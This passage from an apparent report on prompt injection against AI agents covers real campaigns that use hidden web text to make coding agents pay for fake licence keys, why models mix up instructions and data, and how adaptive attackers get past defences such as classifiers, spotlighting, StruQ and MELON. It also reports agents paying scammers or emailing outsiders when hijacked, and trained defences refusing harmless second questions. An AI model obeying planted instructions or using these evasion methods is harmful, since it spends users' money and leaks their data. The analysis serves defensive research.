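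At least one group appears to be after money. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) describes a website that targets coding agents by posing as the documentation for a piece of Python software. The operators filled it with search terms so that an agent looking for help with a programming error would find it. They used off-screen text and metadata intended for search engines to tell the agent that it must buy a $3 licence key to fix the error. The operators take payment by card or cryptocurrency, and the site returns a fake key. Zscaler found ten software repositories from the same source, each linked to a similar site.

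To test the trick, Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models, using no real money. The agent made the payment with four of them: two versions of Llama, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. If the agent had needed its user's approval before spending, the user could have stopped all four payments. But the attackers also use the visible page to request the same payment from human programmers, so adding the hidden text takes almost no extra effort and can be worthwhile even if it rarely works.

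A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included instructions for models to treat it as genuine. When Zscaler also supplied the real site, none of the 26 models accepted the imitation as real. GPT-5.4 accepted it when the other sources did not include the real address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source.

### The missing victims

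Zscaler found no one whose agent had paid. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asks for, which suggests some earlier fraud. Yet the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, states that the two campaigns caused financial losses. Another entry is titled *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI Agents* (2026), although it concerns the flaws that Capsule discovered and reported. A third credits BioShocking to the University of Washington as well as LayerX, apparently merging two separate studies. Counting incidents from such a database will overstate the harm.

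The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the Copilot Studio flaw as of 24 January 2026. That was two days after the flaw became public and about three months before Capsule described the attack, so the record doesn't cover later attempts on agents with similar weaknesses.

Real losses may have begun with coding tools. The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* mentions that the same weakness has let attackers steal credentials through these tools. But security reporting often calls researchers "attackers" too, so this is weak evidence of crime.

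The small number of known victims is only mildly reassuring, because a user whose assistant leaks a file may see nothing unusual, and the company that runs the assistant holds most of the records that could reveal the theft. Google offers another explanation for the small number. It suggests that criminals weigh costs against returns, and that until recently hijacked AI systems often could not carry out harmful actions reliably. If so, attacks should become more common as agents become more capable, as Google expects.

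### Which flaws become public

A CVE number identifies a security flaw in a public catalogue, which is useful for software that customers must update themselves. A vendor that runs an assistant on its own servers can fix a flaw without telling anyone. Microsoft nevertheless assigned CVE numbers to EchoLeak, the Copilot Studio flaw and the one-click attack on Copilot. Salesforce had issued neither a CVE number nor a public notice for the second Agentforce attack when Capsule published it. Counting CVE numbers would therefore make Microsoft's products look worse than those of vendors that disclose less.

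In November 2025, researchers reported that Perplexity's Comet browser contained an interface with far-reaching control over the user's computer. According to the newsletter aicentral, Perplexity disabled the interface after the report was published but did not announce the change. A month earlier, Perplexity had classified another attack on Comet as having no security impact, although a single crafted link could make the browser send out data from the user's connected services.

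Vendors and researchers also disagree about what counts as a flaw and how severe it is. OpenAI declined the Washington team's report because it lacked a complete injection attack. By that standard, an agent's ability to read across sites is acceptable until someone demonstrates an injection attack that exploits it. The firm Varonis called the one-click attack on Copilot critical, while Microsoft scored it 6.5, or medium, because the victim had to click.

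The groups that published these attacks have possible conflicts of interest. LayerX began selling protection for AI browsers in February 2026 (TechIntelPro, *LayerX Launches Agentic Browser Protection Solution*, 2026), four months before it published BioShocking. Zscaler's report describes its sandbox results as "measurable real-world impact" and ends with the name under which Zscaler's own product detects the fake sites. Brave publicised attacks on AI browsers within hours of the launch of Atlas in October 2025 (Fortune, 2025), and it makes a competing browser. Even the university study had partial funding from Microsoft, whose Edge was among the safer products. However, the University of Washington disclosed the gift, and the researchers released their test pages for others to use.

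Such interests affect which products researchers attack and how alarming their reports sound, but they do not make a demonstration false. A vendor's response often provides an independent check. OpenAI fixed Atlas, which is good evidence that BioShocking worked there. The makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma never replied, so the only evidence for those products is LayerX's own account.

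## Why can a language model not reliably tell instructions from data?

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in an ordinary model forces it to treat them differently. This usual explanation for prompt injection is correct but incomplete. Even a model that could identify the source of every token would have trouble, because many legitimate tasks require it to act on what outsiders have written. Attackers can also keep trying until an attack succeeds.

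### Why the SQL fix does not carry over

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. An SQL injection works because a website pastes a visitor's text into such a command. Parameterised queries prevent this. The website first sends a command with a blank in it, for example to find the customer whose name is in the blank. The database parses the command and determines its structure before it takes the visitor's text. It then compares that text with the stored names without parsing it, so it treats any SQL the visitor types as a name to search for.

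Parameterised SQL queries can separate commands from data because SQL has a formal grammar, so a parser can tell the command from the value. Natural language has no such grammar, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out. A language model also has no later stage at which to insert the data after the command has been parsed. To summarise an email, the model has to process the email's words in the same way as the request for a summary.

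Developers can put markers around the email and train the model to treat anything inside them as data. But the model learns how much weight to give the markers only from examples. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured this in four open models. They wrapped identical web text in different markers and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise each marker's effect on the model's internal values. When they marked genuine user messages as tool output, the probe still gave the messages a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, so their style outweighed the label.

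The same measure predicted which attacks worked. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a secret file, keeping the malicious command fixed and varying the text around it. The success rate rose from 2% when the command registered least as user text to 70% when it registered most. Some of the effective versions stated that the command came from the user. The probed models were moderate in size, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may separate roles better.

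### The confused deputy

David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, warned that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection could leave developers waiting for an equivalent fix. He suggested thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a program that someone with little authority tricks into misusing its own authority. For example, a print service might be able to read every file on an office computer. An employee who isn't allowed to open a colleague's payslip could then see it by asking the service to print it.

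The print service is easy to fix by checking the employee's permissions before opening the file. An email assistant that forwards bank messages at a stranger's request makes the same mistake, but is harder to fix. The assistant's action results from everything in its context, so the software can't easily tell whose request it is carrying out. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate injection. He advises developers to limit the damage a successful injection can do, and to consider not using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

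He also fears that prompt injection will follow the same course as SQL injection. Attackers were using SQL injection in the 1990s, but it peaked around 2010, after many websites depended on databases they hadn't protected. Safer defaults made the attack rare only after a decade of break-ins.

### Separating the two inside the model

Researchers have tried to build the missing boundary into the model. The best-developed attempt is *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025). A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a word normally has the same embedding wherever it comes from. ASIDE takes the numbers in each data token's embedding in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The word "send" therefore has one embedding when it comes from the user and another when it comes from an email. The surrounding software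 selects which embedding to use, and an attacker cannot change that selection by typing a fake marker.

Zverev and colleagues then trained the altered models on ordinary examples of instructions and data, with no attacks among them. They tested separation by placing a stray instruction either among the instructions, where the model should follow it, or in the data, where it should not. Separation scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than for the same models without the rotation. On one set of injection attacks, the average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On another set, the average fell only from 45% to 36%, and the rate rose for one of the six models.

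The rotation helps, but a model still has to learn to use the information about where a token came from, and these models often failed to. They were also small (7 to 13 billion parameters), and the tests covered only single exchanges in which the developer knew in advance what was data. An agent that takes dozens of steps, some based on what it has just read, is a harder case.

### When the data is supposed to give instructions

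An agent sometimes needs to follow instructions in data, such as when a user tells it to handle the request in a support ticket or install a program using its instruction file. Suppose a ticket contains the sentence "Please pay the attached invoice today." The agent should pay if the finance manager wrote it, but the same sentence is an attack if a stranger submitted it through a public form. A filter that checks only the sentence cannot distinguish these cases, and a model that ignores all instructions in data will fail to pay a genuine invoice.

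Wang and colleagues call these context-dependent tasks, because the right action depends on something the agent learns along the way. They describe five kinds, in which the agent uses what it reads to:

- choose a tool
- fill in a detail such as an account number
- decide between two courses of action
- make a calculation
- follow instructions that the user has told it to follow

One review of 41 published defences found that 34 could not support tasks that require the agent to act on outside text, unless a person helped. None of the five benchmarks it examined included such tasks. These benchmarks therefore overrate defences that make the agent disregard outside text, because they count the attacks stopped but don't test the tasks the agent can no longer do.

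Wang and colleagues built their own benchmark and tested eight defences on it. The strictest nearly eliminated attacks that switched the agent to a different tool, but the agent then completed fewer than 30% of its legitimate tasks. Attacks that kept the same tool but changed an account number or a fact in the agent's reasoning remained largely effective against all eight defences. The only model tested was GPT-4o-mini, which is old and weak by current standards, so the exact rates are weak evidence about today's products, but the gap in the benchmarks does not depend on the model.

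Identifying a text's author is not always enough either. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, imagine an email that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The agent has to determine whether that statement is true, and separating instructions from data would not help because the statement is not an instruction. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's test report, Mythos 5.1 resists indirect injection better than its predecessors but is still relatively weak at rejecting claims of authorisation that it cannot verify.

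### A hundred attempts

If injection attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who sends 100 emails is therefore more likely than not to get past a defence that stops 99% of attacks. Reducing p to 0.01% lowers the chance to about 1%.

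Real attempts are not independent, partly because some targets are much weaker than others. If one assistant in a hundred followed every injection and the rest followed none, the average success rate would be 1%, but someone who picked an assistant at random and attacked it 100 times would also have only a 1% chance of success. Tests show a milder version of this effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded in 4.7% of cases on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred.

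The formula can also underestimate an attacker's success, because it assumes that attackers never improve. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 150 situations where the user had not authorised it to send anything. With a fixed set of emails, it sent a message in 0.67% of cases. They then had a second instance of Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the emails and revise them after each failure, for up to 45 attempts per situation. This succeeded in 96.7% of cases, whereas 45 independent attempts at the original rate would have succeeded in about 26%. Most of the gain came before any revision. The attacking instance had seen the assistant's system prompt, and its first email worked 61.4% of the time. A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence of how an assistant will fare against a capable attacker.

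Attackers can also reuse a text that works. The best emails from this experiment worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, which gives defenders some chance to notice an attacker searching for a working text, but an attacker who practises on their own account produces no such failures in the victim's logs.

### Does the rate have to be zero?

People receive fraudulent messages every day and mostly cope, and banks and mail systems are worth using despite some fraud. Models are also getting better at resisting prompt injection. According to The Decoder, the attack success rate in Gray Swan's 15-attempt test fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports a 3.77% success rate per attempt for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, and cautions that such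 figures are not the probability of a real breach.

Models can also use the kind of guidance that helps people. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents an email thread containing a request the user had authorised and an unauthorised request to write to an outsider. GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider in 34% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, both rates fell to zero, and GPT-5.2's fell from 65% to 12%. Nobody was trying to deceive the agents, so the test shows only that a clear rule reduces mistakes when there is no attack.

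This seems the right way to think about the problem, but it means the acceptable rate of successful attacks depends on the product. If 10,000 employees each receive one malicious email and 0.1% of such emails work, the attacker can expect ten successes. That may be tolerable if the assistant only drafts replies, but clearly not if it can pay invoices. The success rate also varies with the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that attackers got through within 200 attempts in 57.1% of cases in a system that operated a graphical interface, even with safeguards on.

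The comparison with people is also imperfect, because an employee who is unsure about a payment can telephone the person who requested it, and one employee's gullibility does not make the others gullible. Millions of users share the same model, so a text that fools it once may work against many of them until the vendor responds.

### Unsolved, or impossible?

No general-purpose agent is known to resist every prompt injection. Several papers claim that such resistance is impossible, but each proof covers less than the paper's title or abstract suggests.

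Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider models that process trusted and untrusted text together. They conclude that no defence working entirely inside such a model can guarantee that decisions such as calling a tool depend only on what the untrusted text means, and never on how it is encoded. One reason is that the same tokens appear in both kinds of text, so the model cannot always recover a token's origin. Another is that training can cover only finitely many of the unlimited ways to encode any message.

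The argument shows that training examples alone cannot provide a guarantee, though such a model may still behave correctly on texts that nobody has tested. The requirement is an odd definition of safety, because an agent that obeyed every planted request, however the attacker phrased it, would meet it. The theorem does not cover designs in which separate software authorises each action, or models with built-in labels, among which Pant and colleagues count ASIDE. Many attacks still succeeded against ASIDE, so a design that falls outside the theorem is not necessarily safe.

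*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a limit for a narrower class of defences, those that rewrite prompts before the model sees them. If the rewriting changes smoothly with the prompt and leaves all safe prompts unchanged, some borderline prompt must also pass through unchanged. The proof does not cover defences that can reject a prompt.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give a simpler argument that is harder to get around. An agent may face two situations that look identical to it, one where the department head approved a refund and one where a fraudster invented the approval. The agent must pay with the same probability q in both. It is then wrong with probability q when the claim is false and 1 − q when it is true. These probabilities add up to 1, so making one error less likely makes the other more likely. The argument applies equally to a human clerk, and separating instructions from data better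 would not change it.

The argument holds only while the two situations look identical to the agent, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they have not shown that such a pair always exists. An agent that can check a digital signature or ask the department head no longer has to guess. How often an agent has to guess therefore depends on how many of the claims it reads can be checked and whether the user will put up with being asked.

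## How well do training and filtering stop injected instructions?

Most defences are designed to stop an injection before the agent acts on it. Developers can train or prompt the model to ignore instructions in outside text, or they can screen the text before the model reads it. These defences often get nearly perfect scores on published tests. They do much worse when the attacker can see what fails and try again, so a defence's success rate means little unless the reader knows how hard the attacker tried.

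### Marking, training and screening

Spotlighting requires no change to the model. The product's software puts markers around outside text, and the system prompt includes an instruction to treat marked text as data. In a stricter version, the software inserts a marker between all the words, so an attacker cannot end the marked passage early by typing a fake closing marker. Prompt sandwiching is an even simpler method in which the software repeats the user's request after the outside text.

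An instruction hierarchy is a ranking of sources that a model learns in training. The system prompt ranks above the user's request, which ranks above anything a tool returns. The training examples contain conflicts between these sources and teach the model to follow the higher-ranking one. If an email retrieved by a tool contains an instruction to forward the user's bank messages, the model should ignore it because tool output ranks lowest. However, the model still has to identify where each piece of text came from, and Ye and colleagues found that the style of a text can outweigh its label.

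Other methods train the model on examples of injection. StruQ uses reserved separators to divide the prompt into an instruction field and a data field, and trains the model to follow only the instructions in the instruction field. Some training examples have an instruction planted in the data, and the correct answer does not follow it. SecAlign pairs each correct answer with a wrong one that follows the planted instruction, and trains the model to make the correct answer more probable relative to the wrong one. Meta SecAlign applies the same method to a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B.

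A classifier is a separate program that reads incoming text and estimates how likely it is to contain an injection. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the product blocks or removes the text. Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. A developer can add a classifier to any product, but has to choose the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text.

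Vendors also use automated red-teaming, in which an attacking model searches for texts that hijack the vendor's own model. The vendor trains its model to resist these texts, then runs the search again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this kind of training, with an attacker called GPT-Red. The training aims to strengthen resistance without making the model worse at legitimate tasks. GPT-Red can search for new weaknesses as the model improves, whereas StruQ's training attacks stay the same.

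### AgentDojo and its fixed attacks

Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments published in 2024. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists four environments: a bank, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and an office with email and files. Together they contain 97 user tasks, such as paying the bill described in a certain file. AgentDojo combines these tasks with attackers' goals, such as sending a particular message to an outside address, to produce 629 attack cases. In each case, it places text telling the agent to carry out the attacker's goal in something the agent will read during the task.

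The agent uses its tools as it would in a real product, and each call changes the simulated data. A program then checks whether the bill was paid and whether the outside message was sent. AgentDojo therefore gives separate scores for usefulness (the share of user tasks the agent completes) and security (the share of attack cases in which the attacker reaches the goal). It also measures how many user tasks the agent completes under attack.

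Defenses need to be scored on both attack success and task completion, because an agent that did nothing would be perfectly secure. In tests by Ying and colleagues, an undefended agent completed 85% of its tasks when nobody attacked it, and the most effective of seven attacks succeeded in 45% of cases. Protect AI's classifier reduced that attack's success rate to under 4%, but the agent then completed only 40% of its tasks, even with no attack, because each detection ended the task. Spotlighting reduced the attack's success rate to 0.3%, and the agent completed 62.5% of its tasks.

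These attacks are hand-written templates that anyone can download, so a defence can score well by recognising their wording. In most uses of machine learning, a system that has learned only familiar cases is still useful because many new cases resemble them, but an attacker will look for the cases it has not learned.

A low attack success rate can also come from the model rather than the defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of cases with no defence, so any defence added to that model would appear to work.

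Wang and colleagues found that most evaluations of defences still relied on hand-written attacks, although automated ones had become common in research. Ying and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.65% for AgentVisor, their own defence, in which another model checks each tool call. They deliberately tested it only against hand-written attacks, so the result is little evidence of how well it would stop an attacker who knows how it works.

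### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

The most important test of these defences is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025). Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions attacked 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. As is standard in computer security, they assumed that the attacker knows the defence's design and has plenty of computing power.

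All their attacks used the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, tries them on the defended system, keeps the most promising and uses the results to write better ones. The researchers ran this loop in four ways:

- **Gradients:** a program optimised the text with the help of the model's weights. The researchers found this method unreliable and used it on only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning:** an attacking model wrote a text, saw the response and a score, and tried again for up to five rounds. The scores were then used to adjust the attacking model's weights.
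- **Search:** a language model revised the best texts found so far, and another model rated the results from 1 to 10. The search could query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario.
- **People:** more than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes.

The table shows how the search performed against the defences the researchers added to an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard template. The search succeeds in a scenario if it finds at least one text that works.

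| Defence | User tasks completed | Success of fixed attack | Success of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor (Google's filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but it also nearly halved the number of tasks the agent completed. In the scenarios where the search succeeded, it used little of its budget, finding the first working text after a median of 14 queries against spotlighting and 46 against PIGuard.

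Training on known attacks did no better. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, and the search raised it to 96%. Against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every case, mostly with texts that imitated system-level instructions. This test was easier for the attacker than hijacking an agent, because the attack only had to make the model print a fixed phrase. Attacks on both jailbreak defences succeeded at least 98% of the time.

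Two of the defences rely on a secret test. Data Sentinel asks a separate model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails, the text has probably changed its behaviour, and Data Sentinel flags the text. The attack got around this with text that redefined the user's task without disturbing the secret test. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a request to summarise in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool calls both times, the outside text probably caused them. The attack succeeded in 76% of scenarios on Llama 3.3 70B without any information about MELON. Given a description of MELON, the attacking model wrote texts that had a different effect depending on which task the agent was doing, and success rose to 95%.

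Many of the successful texts presented the attacker's goal as a routine step needed for the user's task. Repeating the user's request therefore did not help, since an agent following it would still carry out the supposed step. Classifiers also had little to detect because the texts resembled ordinary office procedures.

The results are less uniform for GPT-5 Mini. With no defence, the fixed attack never succeeded against it, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate to 47%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences do not improve robustness, which seems too strong given this drop. However, they also report that the search's results varied widely between runs, and they expect repeated runs to defeat GPT-5 Mini too.

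### The human competition

Participants in the competition saw the user's task and the attacker's goal, wrote a text and watched what the agent did with it. They did not know whether a defence was present. Collectively, they solved all 40 challenges. People and the search both attempted 29 scenarios. People collectively succeeded in all 29, and the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario but the search ran only once. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

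Some defences still lowered the share of submissions that worked. MELON reduced it from 11.1% to 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on. People still beat MELON, but a reduction of that size could matter if a vendor notices failed attempts and closes the accounts behind them. Spotlighting had no consistent effect. The rate fell from 10.9% to 2.7% on Grok 4 but rose from 28.8% to 43.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Participants chose how much effort to spend on each challenge, so some of these differences may reflect who took part.

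The study shows that a determined attacker can beat these defences, but it does not estimate how often attackers will do so in practice. The attackers could test their texts on the system they wanted to hijack, and in the attacks on classifiers the search also received the classifier's confidence score. Someone attacking a stranger's email assistant would know much less, but they could often practise on their own account, and the attacks in the study needed a median of only 14 queries.

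### AutoDojo's weaker attacker

Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo to measure what a less privileged attacker can do. The attacker does not know which defence the agent uses or what its user will ask for, and can observe only when an attack succeeds. For example, an attacker trying to redirect payments could count the payments that arrive. The attacker plants one text, such as a hotel review, which has to work for every request that leads an agent to read it.

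The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the attacks. It starts with a ranked list of existing attack texts, which shows how many user requests each one worked on. It analyses why some did better than others, infers the likely type of defence and writes a new text. AutoDojo tries this text on the agent and adds the result to the list. The process runs for only six rounds.

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences. On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but AutoDojo's attacks succeeded in 28.0% of cases. Switching from fixed attacks to AutoDojo raised the success rate from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI's classifier, and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, which uses a language model to remove injected text. On the more resistant Gemini 2.5 Flash, AutoDojo's rate against PIGuard was only 4.6%. These figures are far lower than the 71% that Nasr and colleagues obtained against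 PIGuard. The two studies used different models and tasks, but a filter probably protects against an attacker with limited feedback and few attempts. However, PIGuard and Protect AI also reduced the number of completed tasks by a quarter to a half on every model.

The risk also depends on how much the user's request leaves to outside text. Ma and colleagues divided requests into three groups. Some specify everything, such as changing an address to one the user supplies. Others name the action but leave out details, such as paying a bill whose amount is in a file. The most open requests leave the action itself to outside text, such as doing everything on an online to-do list. Against GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the request specified everything and 54.2% when it left the action open. As with instructions in a support ticket, a filter can hardly distinguish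 a planted item on a to-do list from a genuine one.

Defences that restrict the agent's actions did not show this pattern, and CaMeL, which works in this way, was the most effective overall.

### What the defences learn, and false alarms

A defence trained on attacks may learn to recognise surface features that those attacks happen to share, such as the word "override". If such a feature predicts the label "attack" or "harmless" better than the text's actual purpose does in the training data, the model can get most of the labels right by using the feature alone. A model that does this will miss attacks without the feature and reject harmless texts that have it.

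*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used only harmless texts to test whether trained defenses rely on surface cues. Attacks in the training data for StruQ and SecAlign tend to come late in the prompt, so a model might learn to distrust whatever comes last. One experiment put two unrelated exam questions in the same prompt. An ordinary Llama 3 model refused 4% of general-knowledge questions in second place. After StruQ training, it refused 90% of them, but only 6% of those in first place. A Mistral model with SecAlign training refused 89.6% in second place and 1.1% in first. A user who asks two questions in one message could easily have the second one refused.

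Another experiment used 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. Lakera Guard, a commercial classifier, flagged 58.5% of them, compared with 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts. The rates were 53.9% and 13.8% for Protect AI's classifier, and 11.5% and 7.4% for PromptGuard 2. Li and colleagues conclude that a single such word can raise false refusals by up to 50%, but this compares two different sets of prompts. In a better test, they removed the suspicious words from the 113 prompts. Protect AI's rate then fell by 30 percentage points and PromptGuard 2's by 10, to under 2%. Lakera Guard's fell by only 11 points, to 47.7%, so most of its false alarms had some other cause.

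False alarms can far outnumber real detections because most text is harmless. Suppose a company's assistant reads 10,000 emails, ten of which contain injections. Suppose also that its classifier wrongly flags 7.4% of harmless emails, the rate for PromptGuard 2 on ordinary prompts. The classifier would flag about 739 harmless emails and at most ten malicious ones. If the product deletes flagged emails, users lose hundreds of genuine messages. If it asks users to review them, they may soon approve everything. The company can raise the threshold for flagging, but then more attacks will get through.

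Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers a useful part of a larger defence because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks. This has some value, since Google's scan of the web found mostly crude attempts. But a classifier that halves the number of completed tasks would be hard to justify in a product that constantly acts on outside text.

### What vendors reported in 2026

The newest commercial models resist injection much better than the models in these studies. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, withstood 99.79% of indirect injection attempts in an internal test, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rate fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.99% of direct injection attempts.

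There is good reason to expect some real improvement from training with GPT-Red, which generates new attacks throughout the process. Nasr and colleagues point out that image classifiers became meaningfully robust only when developers trained them this way. But that robustness covered only the kinds of attack used in training. OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train GPT-6 Astra and to test its resistance to injection, so the model may do worse against attackers who use different strategies. OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreaks from an attacker it had kept out of training, which makes that set a more demanding test of whether robustness carries over.

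Safeguards around the model greatly reduced successful attacks when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent in May 2026. VentureBeat reports that, with extended reasoning on, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. With reasoning off and safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments. The underlying model had also improved, since attacks on the earlier Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 50.7% of the time without safeguards.

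Safeguards helped less in a longer attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, a test Anthropic reported in February. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Opus 4.6 is an older model and was tested in a different setting, so the results do not show that Opus 4.8's safeguards would also become less effective over 200 attempts.

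Anthropic also uses a test that it developed with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. TechFeed reports that the test has 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, and 1,130 widely applicable attacks. Claude Opus 5's attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts comes from this test, and its rate on one attempt was 0.2%. The test replaced an older one that no longer distinguished between Claude models because they had become so good at it. If nobody rewrote the 1,130 attacks for Opus 5, the new test has the same limitation as AgentDojo's fixed templates, although its attacks are probably much stronger.

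The following table collects these results, with OpenAI's scores converted to attack success rates.

| Model and setting | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
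| Claude Opus 4.8, browser | Rate per attempt | Off | 31.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser | Rate per attempt | On | 0.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | Not given | Not given | 0% of 129 scenarios | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan test | 1 | Not given | 0.2% | TechFeed |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan test | 15 | Not given | 2.0% | TechFeed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's internal test | Rate per query | Not given | 3.77% | OpenAI |
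| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's internal test | Rate per query | Not given | 0.21% | OpenAI |

The Decoder describes Opus 5 as nearly immune in Anthropic's own software, which suggests that safeguards were on for the browser result.

### Why the vendors' figures cannot be ranked

GPT-6 Astra's 0.21% and Opus 5's 0.2% come from different tests, so they do not show that the two models are equally safe. OpenAI's figure is an average over the queries in attacks by its own GPT-Red. Anthropic's is for a single attempt with attacks from the test it built with Gray Swan. Whichever model faced the stronger attacks could be the safer one.

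The attack success rate also depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per scenario. The rate per scenario is usually higher, and it rises with the number of attempts. The table lists both 17.8% and 78.6% for Opus 4.6 in the same setting without safeguards, and a vendor could truthfully report either figure.

Vendors also choose which settings to report. The prompt injection section of OpenAI's April 2026 report on GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services (VentureBeat). OpenAI has since dropped that test because recent models score too well on it, which is reasonable but makes long-term comparisons harder. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) warns that results in research papers are not directly comparable either, because defences intervene at different points.

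Gray Swan's tests solve part of the problem because the same attacks can be run on models from several companies. The Decoder's article on Claude Opus 4.5 reported attack success rates as high as 92% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, compared with 63% for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts. That was good evidence that Opus 4.5 was more resistant to those attacks. The evidence would be stronger if no vendor had helped design the test, as Anthropic did with the newer one, and if the attackers had equal time to adapt to each model.

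### What a low rate means for a deployer

A low attack success rate on a fixed test is good evidence that a product will resist attacks copied from the internet. When a vendor repeats the same test on a new model, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, a fall in the rate is a reason to upgrade. Neither result gives the probability that an attacker will hijack a particular company's agent, which depends on the agent's tools, how open-ended its users' requests are and whether the attacker can practise on a copy of it. A company building a browser agent would have learned very little from Opus 4.6's perfect result in a restricted coding environment.

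A company therefore has to test its own product, with its own tools and typical requests. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers full details of the defences, since a real attacker may learn them. The testers should attack each task many times and record how many tasks they eventually break and how many attempts it takes. They should also run the agent on harmless emails that contain commands, deadlines or words such as "override", because otherwise a filter that blocks too much will look successful. The company needs to repeat all of these tests when the vendor changes the model or its safeguards.

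Passing even a thorough test shows only that the testers found no working attack in the time they had. That result alone does not justify giving the agent permissions whose misuse the company could not tolerate.

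## Can an application be designed so that a successful injection does little harm?

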